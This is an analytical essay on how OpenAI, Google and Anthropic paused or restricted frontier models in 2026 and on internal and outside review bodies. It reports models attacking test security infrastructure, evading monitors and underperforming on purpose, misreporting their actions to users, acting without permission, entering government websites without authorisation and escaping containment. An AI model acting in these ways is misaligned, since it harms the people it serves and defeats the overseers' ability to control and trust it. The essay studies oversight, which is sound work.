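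OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being monitored, or about a sixth of the combined total. Monitoring is near the bottom of the response ladder, but it is expensive at OpenAI's scale.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. Four days later, Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

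### The evidence for the Critical rating

OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build working attacks from software flaws that are already public. Astra scored 100 percent. In case answers had leaked into the training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent serious flaws, which it says were disclosed from June to August 2026. Astra succeeded much more often on this test than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens.

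During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is stronger evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised them. Experts then assessed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The model found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

A Critical rating requires success against "many" hardened systems or a new kind of attack. The company publicly described only two targets, so outsiders can't fully check that Astra met the definition. A lower rating would have been more convenient for the company, so any error is unlikely to have been in its favour. The published scores also come from the version of Astra that vetted defenders would get, which has looser limits than the one for ordinary customers.

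As evidence for its safeguards, OpenAI reported in the same post that Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share that got through by almost four fifths, but attackers can try more than once. If five attempts were independent, at least one would get past Astra's refusals 36 percent of the time, and past Sol's 93 percent of the time. Separate classifiers and account monitoring have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk.

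The company also tested whether models would repeat the Hugging Face incident. It gave them the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A model that recognised the test would also have avoided the attack, so Astra's result is reassuring only if Astra didn't recognise it.

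OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI admitted, Axios reported, that the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The company warned ordinary users that its monitors might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

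OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that these results came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Even so, OpenAI was releasing a model that was harder to monitor just after making monitoring one of its main protections.

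### What followed from the finding and what from the incident

OpenAI's explanations vary. On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. The second account fits the dates better. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, it had begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reports that OpenAI staff at a security conference earlier in the week of the Astra announcement described slowing tests while they upgraded security.

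| Step | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident |
| Testing whether models attack the infrastructure around a task | Hugging Face incident |
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet the new security controls | Astra finding |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | Astra finding |
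| Restricting Astra's advanced cyber functions at release | Astra finding |
| Holding back the largest training run | Both, but mainly the incident |
| Rewriting the Preparedness Framework | Both |

Fortune reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety. The table suggests that an accident prompted most of the pause. The test result led to tighter security, more monitoring and a restricted release, which are milder responses than a pause.

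The formal Critical rating changed very little because OpenAI had already acted as though Astra might be Critical, so the protections were ready by 1 September. A "cannot rule out" finding ought to work this way. But OpenAI may instead have waited to confirm the highest level of danger until it could announce in the same post that its safeguards were good enough. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

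### The framework that OpenAI promised to revise

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it plans to rewrite its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training and better reflect what future models can do. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the existing framework dates from 2023, when the critical thresholds were still hypothetical. OpenAI approved Astra's release under that framework.

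OpenAI does not seem to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, and the latest version is still version 2, dated 15 April 2025. The separate Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. For more than three months, OpenAI has therefore been applying rules that it considers inadequate. The delay leaves outsiders unable to tell which parts of the old text the company still regards as binding, though it is reasonable to be cautious about rewriting the rules in a hurry, especially with a model waiting for approval.

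### OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described this as a delay, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the company was abandoning the release and would work on the safety of later, more capable models.

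GPT-6.1 was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways that matter for safety. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Persistence probably contributed to both the improvement and the safety problems, because a model that keeps trying after a setback is more useful but also more likely to try something it shouldn't.

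The week before, OpenAI had separately stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases entering government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI had thus paused training again about four weeks after restarting the large run. The incidents appear to date from June, about three months before the public learned of them, so they don't show that August's safeguards had failed.

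### Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September Google announced its most capable model, Gemini 4 Argon, and gave it only to vetted cybersecurity experts. Kavukcuoglu (2026) wrote in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's level of capability called for a "phased approach". According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Google wanted to avoid misuse by hackers and voluntarily gave the US government early access.

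According to Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, Google said that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get the model next, but it gave no date for a general launch. On 13 October, 13 days after the restriction began, Kavukcuoglu announced that the model was available to everyone.

Giving defenders a head start makes sense if they use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. Thirteen days is enough to find many flaws but may be too short to repair them across large organisations, which often need to test a fix before installing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's account of the model's safety, was published on the day the restriction ended. The company's longer safety report, also from October, has sections on testing by independent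 outsiders. While the restriction was in force, people had less information for judging whether it was strict enough.

### Anthropic delays a release, internal use and training

Amodei announced several delays in his essay of 30 November, and press reports conflated some of them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that a model's release was delayed by six weeks, while Lotz reported that the six-week delay applied to the next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Amodei's own words, which CyberScoop quotes at length, show three separate decisions.

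Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because it had found that its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for models that capable. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. It also delayed pretraining its next model, mainly to secure model weights and improve its alignment work. This delay was precautionary, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

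Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Unlike the two other companies, it already had outside evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture working inside the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

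Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors don't punish caution, especially as the company had been listed for less than two weeks. Rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had also circulated over the weekend and may have raised the price.

### Dangerous abilities, weak safeguards and bad behaviour

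| Decision | Finding | Action | Condition for lifting it | Who outside could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Bad behaviour: less honest than its predecessor and more likely to overstep | Cancelled the release | None, because work moved to later models | Nobody, as far as reports show |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Dangerous ability: hackers could misuse it | Gave access only to vetted defenders | Phased rollout with no date | The US government and external testers |
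| Anthropic, new frontier models | Weak safeguards: classifiers below the required standard | Paused general release | Better classifiers | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic, one frontier model | Testing and controls unfinished | Limited use by staff | More testing, stronger monitoring and controls | Embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic, next model | No specific failure | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Satisfactory progress, with a review in January | Embedded evaluators |

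Of these, only the Argon restriction was the kind of response to a dangerous capability that safety frameworks anticipate. OpenAI took the strongest action in the table when it rejected GPT-6.1, but it did so because of how the model behaved. GPT-6.1 may have been no more dangerous in an attacker's hands than the Astra model already on sale, and the "bar" that Jain referred to isn't one of the capability levels in the Preparedness Framework.

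The distinction between dangerous abilities and bad behaviour affects when a company can safely lift a restriction. A dangerous ability usually remains, so the decision depends on whether the protections around it are strong enough. The company can improve weak classifiers and test them again without changing the model. Fixing bad behaviour requires changing the model, and it is harder to confirm that the fix worked. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause. A company would need new tests that were not used in the repair.

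All the stated conditions are vague. "Satisfied" and "confident" describe the company's state of mind, and none of the announcements gave a score that a classifier or model must reach. OpenAI's August requirements for restarting its large run come closest to being checkable, because OpenAI had publicly described the isolation, network controls and monitoring it was introducing, but it still decided for itself when these were in place.

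### Praise and criticism

Barez called OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 great news, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process and asked for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the response was proportionate or excessive.

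Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was less impressed by pauses in general and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*, a post by lamplighter (2026) on the forum Drudge Retort, quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen's similar complaint that without mandatory standards, the public is simply trusting the companies. Van Hollen had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing the first Astra and was still waiting for answers to key questions almost four weeks after the release.

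Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the company's strategy of leading the race in order to raise everyone's standards. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and that rivals who copy the company therefore race faster towards a level of safety that is still too low.

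Amodei replies that other companies do copy good practices, because recruits and customers ask for them, and that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He proposes legislation that includes "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He and his critics are closer on testing than their tone suggests, but they still differ over speed. Nolan reports that Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, whereas Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days.

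### Whether graduated responses worked

The Astra case is good evidence that a framework can lead to early action. OpenAI had defined a Critical cyber capability in advance. When it could no longer rule one out, it acted within a day, before it had proof, and accepted a delay to its most valuable product. A company without such a definition might have spent weeks arguing about whether the results mattered. OpenAI's response was also graduated, combining partial pauses, tighter security and restricted access rather than stopping all work.

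The evidence that responses match severity is weaker. OpenAI gave Astra the highest rating on its scale and released it two days later, then cancelled GPT-6.1. There is no public evidence that GPT-6.1 was more capable of attacks than Astra, so someone who knew only the capability levels would have predicted the opposite decisions. Both decisions may still have been right, because Astra had passed its behavioural tests and GPT-6.1 had not.

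Companies also drew different conclusions from similar warnings. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet OpenAI, not Anthropic, paused in mid-August. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports Anthropic's position that its most capable models needed no pause if the safeguards in its 186-page risk report were followed. By November Anthropic was holding models back too. Its models and safeguards may have changed in between, but a shared standard would have made it possible to judge whether OpenAI had been too cautious in August or Anthropic not cautious enough.

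No one knows whether any of these measures prevented harm, and an absence of attacks would not settle the question. Companies could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many misuse attempts their safeguards blocked and how many the companies discovered only afterwards.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only those in which a company took action and chose to announce it. A company that explained away a worrying result would have had nothing to announce. Even a detailed report doesn't remove this bias. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei conceded of Anthropic's own disclosures that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball).

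## Review bodies inside AI companies

For each of these decisions, somebody at the company had to judge that a result was bad enough to act on. A standing review body gives that job to a permanent group with a fixed remit. The group can decide cases that a written threshold leaves open, such as a model that speeds up AI progress by a factor of 1.97 when the rule specifies 2. Its members can also remember earlier cases. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a virtual computer, as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold. A month later OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model the same way. People who have worked through one such case can draw on it in the next, and they can expect someone to ask why if they decide differently.

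A standing body can also be ready before a result arrives, because its members already have access to confidential material and know how the tests can mislead. A panel convened for one case may spend its first weeks on appointments and confidentiality agreements. However, permanent members may grow comfortable with the people whose work they judge, and they can repeat a bad early decision in later cases.

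### Design choices

How much such a body matters depends on rules that can look like administrative detail.

| Question | Leaves control with management | Gives the body more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Who may refer a case? | The team responsible for the model | Any employee, director or outside evaluator |
| What do members see? | A summary | Full results and logs, with power to order more tests |
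| When must they decide? | No deadline | By a fixed date, with safeguards in place until then |
| How do they decide? | The chair decides | Recorded votes and written dissents |
| Does the ruling bind? | No, it is advice | Yes, unless someone with authority overrules it |
| Who can overrule it? | The chief executive, without giving reasons | Only the board, with written reasons |
| What does the public see? | The outcome, if the company chooses | The ruling, dissents and any overruling, minus dangerous details |

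If only the team behind a model can refer cases to the review body, the body will never see results that the team has explained away. A deadline for the body's decision is of little use unless the company has decided what happens when the body misses it. If the release then goes ahead, anyone who wants it has a reason to stall the review.

The voting rule affects which mistakes the body tends to make. Suppose five members independently study a dangerous model, and each has a 60 percent chance of recognising the danger. If safeguards require a majority, the body acts 68 percent of the time, but if any two members can trigger them, it acts 91 percent of the time. The two-member rule also causes more false alarms. If each member has a 10 percent chance of wrongly seeing danger in a harmless model, the majority rule puts needless safeguards on fewer than 1 percent of harmless models, and the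 two-member rule on about 8 percent. It would make sense to let two members impose a filter but require a majority to halt development. Under either rule, having five members helps less if they all read the same summary, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's standing review body is the Safety Advisory Group. Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership appoints members to one-year terms, which it can renew. Staff send the group a report on a model's capabilities, and the group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more research. If the model has crossed one, the group then judges the safeguards and can recommend stronger ones or a narrower release. The chair makes the final decision within the group. The framework also includes a fast track for severe risks that develop suddenly.

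The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's recommendations. The 2023 version of the framework explicitly allowed leadership to decide without the group, so members couldn't block a release by failing to agree.

The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand information, and the board can reverse them. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the committee, which had the power to delay a release. During OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that kept the committee under the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Kolter has a seat on the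 foundation's board but not on the company's.

Formally, the committee is the strongest check at OpenAI because it can stop a release that the chief executive wants. But it can do so only if it learns about a disputed case in time. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, but the public usually learns only the final classification, so outsiders can't tell how often leadership has rejected the group's advice.

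The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required governance bodies to approve the response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. It named three councils as examples: the AGI Safety Council, led by the company's co-founder Shane Legg; the Responsibility and Safety Council, the company's general internal review group; and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. If a model had reached a Critical Capability Level, such a body also had to find the model's safety case adequate before general release.

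A review body that can approve decisions has more power than one that can only advise. But the words "such as" in Google's framework let the company choose which council reviewed a case, and the framework set no voting rule, deadline or duty to publish the councils' reasons. Outsiders could not tell from it who would decide a difficult case.

### Anthropic's officer, board and Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make these decisions. Williams and Freund trace the officer's post to the company's first policy. The officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts, and receives reports of violations. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", which is much of what a review body does.

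Anthropic makes these judgments mainly when it prepares a Risk Report, which it promises to publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. These internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Specialists draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. The trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, elect some of its directors.

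Only a report that relies heavily on marginal risk to justify going ahead needs approval from both the board and the Trust. This extra check covers the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make. It does not apply if the company convinces itself that its model is safe in absolute terms.

The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August the company reported that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new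 threshold. Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat better, and that may be right. Even so, the chief executive and the officer have more freedom when they both propose and apply the rules than they would if they did only one.

### When Anthropic must seek outside review

Anthropic must have at least one outsider review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version omits too much for a reader to meaningfully judge the conclusions. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can each declare that the public version omits that much. At least 200 employees see the full text and can object if they think the public version leaves out too much.

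A report with few redactions doesn't need outside review because anyone can criticize it. But a heavily redacted report on a model just below the threshold doesn't need outside review either, even though whether the model is below the threshold may be in dispute. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so review should be compulsory for its next heavily redacted report if that report covers a model the company counts as having crossed it.

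Since 29 April 2026, according to Anthropic's change log, the Trust has also been able to request its own reviews, public or private, and must approve the choice of reviewers. It did not request a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should at least do so next time. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research anyway, but the Trust's power to request reviews remains largely untested.

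Reviewers must know how tests for dangerous capabilities can go wrong and must have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their superiors must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

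Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving it. Anthropic can withhold information from them only when the law or the protection of its legal rights requires it. The reviewers assess the information, reasoning and redactions, explain any disagreement, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They may not reveal confidential material such as a model's architecture or cost, but are otherwise free to publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

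Even if everyone keeps to this timetable, the outside comments may appear after the chief executive and the officer have made their decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. That would help most in marginal risk cases, where the two bodies have a decision to make.

### What reviewers found

METR began working on these reports before the current rules. In a 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received the unredacted report on sabotage risk and an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sent the company written questions, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic (2025) also asked METR and the internal team whether its redactions were appropriate. METR still had to take many answers on trust, and its methods would not have worked if a developer had tried to game the review. For the sabotage report on Claude Opus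 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that were left out of the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. It discovered that Anthropic's summary of its staff survey had counted the one missing answer as negative. Readers of the public report could not have found this error.

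METR also disputed Anthropic's argument that the model's inability to fully automate AI research was enough to show that the risk was low. It argued that progress could still speed up dangerously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. METR recommended that future surveys use neutral wording, include more respondents and offer an answer option for probabilities below 1 percent. It wrote one review of the report as it stood and another that allowed for the corrections it expected. METR (2026) recommends the first, harsher version. Without it, readers would have seen only the corrected text and might never have learned what the review had achieved.

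The review was slow, though. METR received the supporting material on 6 March and delivered its final versions 52 days later, on 27 April. By comparison, OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to a public release in 27 days. METR's conclusions also did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that appeared during the review.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, but it did not, and it redacted nothing. METR still said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

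### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. METR had already tried something similar when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. According to METR (2026), the researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and got past the monitors with modest effort. An evaluator who had only read a description of the monitors could not have learned this. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

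The larger arrangement began on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. The company can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

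In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

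Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk under review. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who can't see that evidence have to trust that METR chose the right one.

Anthropic engaged Accenture in September as an embedded evaluator, but the funding complicates trust in the arrangement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture even though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that no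 standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

OpenAI and Google, along with Anthropic and Meta, also gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) than in earlier evaluations. That report was a periodic exercise, whereas METR's team at Anthropic has continuing access.

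### Can an internal body be independent?

The objection to all these arrangements has four premises:

1. The company pays the members, or they depend on it in some other way.
2. They see only what the company shows them.
3. The company can overrule them or end their work.
4. People in that position will not reliably stop a release that the company badly wants.

If all four are true, nobody should count on an internal body when the stakes are highest. Gyges (2026) makes a similar case against embedded evaluators in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges therefore finds it suspicious to present METR as a meaningful check, and thinks doing so looks like an attempt to evade real oversight.

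Defenders of internal review can point to speed, access and expertise. OpenAI's staff reached their first conclusion about Astra after several days of tests, and the company acted at once. Insiders can watch a model during training and question the people who built it. Many of the people who best understand how tests can mislead already work at or close to AI companies. These are good reasons to have an internal review body, but they don't refute any of the four premises.

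Funding and appointment rules can deal with much of the dependence. Pooled funding would stop one company from rewarding a friendly evaluator. Longer fixed terms would help at OpenAI, where advisers who want another year need the approval of the leaders they advise. The Trust's power to approve reviewers takes the final choice away from Anthropic's management. These rules don't remove social ties. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's ban on reviewers who are relatives, partners or housemates of its staff is stricter than a ban on financial interests alone, but it applies to formal reviews of Risk Reports. The July policy predates the embedded team and sets no rules for it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)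 says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

Embedding evaluators in a company is the best answer to selective evidence. An evaluator who can open internal tools and talk to staff doesn't depend on a prepared summary, though six people can examine only a small part of a large company. Anthropic's confidential reporting channels also help, because employees can point to things an evaluator would not have known to look for. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct must also reach at least one board member.

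Management's power to overrule a review body is the hardest problem to solve from inside the company. Publication discourages management from using that power, especially if the company must disclose every case in which management rejected the body's advice. A board committee that can halt a release is a stronger check, provided that it hears about the case beforehand. But directors are still responsible for the company's survival, and an evaluator with an unrestricted right to publish can still lose its access. No internal rule can fully prevent that, because the company can change its own rules.

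The evidence is mixed on whether embedded evaluators will resist pressure. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, exposed a mistake in the company's report and, in November, questioned its assessment that its models had not crossed the automated research threshold by mid-July. A reviewer captured by the company would be unlikely to write this. But criticising a report is easier than stopping a product, and there is no public case of an embedded evaluator trying to block a release.

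A company could make safeguards easier to impose than to lift, which would let insiders act quickly without relying on their independence. The internal body could impose reversible measures alone, on the same day if necessary. Lifting them, or releasing a model while evaluation results are still unclear, would require the agreement of someone whom management neither pays nor appoints. None of the three companies has adopted such a rule.

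## Review by governments and independent experts

People whom the AI companies neither pay nor appoint already review AI models in Brussels, Washington and London, but few of them could hold up a release. An outside body can have four different powers:

- **Seeing:** it can obtain test results, internal documents or the model itself.
- **Advising:** it can recommend a response, which the recipient is free to ignore.
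- **Warning formally:** it can issue a warning that someone with authority has to answer.
- **Stopping:** it can delay, restrict or withdraw a model against the company's wishes.

| Body | See | Advise | Warn formally | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | Through the AI Office | Yes | Yes, by majority vote | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Yes | Receives the panel's warnings | Yes, on the EU market |
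| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement | Yes | No | No |
| US Commerce Department | Through the Center, by agreement | Yes | No | In practice, through export licences |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | Yes | No | No |

A body that sees models only by agreement has to stay on good terms with the companies, which can end the arrangement.

### The EU's scientific panel

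The EU's AI Act lets a panel of up to 60 independent experts issue formal warnings. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's rules. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least four-fifths must be nationals of EU member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of these countries gets between one and three members if it has qualified applicants.

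During their term, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also publish a declaration of interests. Past employment at a provider is allowed, and the European Commission's list of members includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024. The list also includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, as chair.

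The panel's formal warning is called a qualified alert. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An alert goes through these steps:

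1. Members draft the alert, on their own initiative if they wish. It must give the facts, the panel's reasons and a contact at the company.
2. A majority of all members must support it, which means 31 on a full panel.
3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. It can ask for more information first, and the alert does not count as complete until the panel has provided it.
4. The Office either closes the alert or, after informing a board of national representatives, opens an investigation or other measures.

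"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, which is sensible for a warning and would let the panel act on a "cannot rule out" finding. The procedure is more demanding. To get confidential documents, the member leading a task needs the support of a third of the panel and then the AI Office's approval. Only that member and two colleagues may see what the company sends, so at least 28 of the 31 members needed to pass an alert would vote without having read those documents. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office requests, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative do it unpaid.

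### What the AI Office can do

Once it has an alert, the AI Office can require documents from the company. Under Article 92, it can then evaluate the model itself, with help from panel members, and ask for access to the source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for ignoring one. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the company's commitments binding.

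These actions increase in severity, but the Act gives little detail on which finding leads to which action. The Commission may ask a company to reduce risks only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for a withdrawal, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". A company therefore can't tell from the text which result would make it lose access to the European market.

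The Commission appointed the AI Act's scientific panel on 1 June 2026, and Article 90 of the Act has applied since 2 August, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped their developers' control. It then helped write the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every time a model had breached containment, whether the breach had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

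The Commission's accounts of these two meetings mention no qualified alert. The panel could have issued one without an announcement, because the regulation requires it to publish its opinions and recommendations but doesn't mention publishing alerts. On the public evidence, the panel has given advice but has not yet used its distinctive power to issue alerts.

Asking companies questions is a reasonable first step when the facts are unclear, but it leaves the Commission relying on their answers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They want the Commission to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, and they want the EU to be able to verify what companies declare about their own tests.

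The law may also have a gap. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Restriction, withdrawal and recall make sense for a product on sale, but they do little about the dangers of a model that its developer hasn't released.

### Early access in the United States

The US federal government has relied on agreements with companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release if the developer volunteers them. Anthropic and OpenAI have volunteered models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute.

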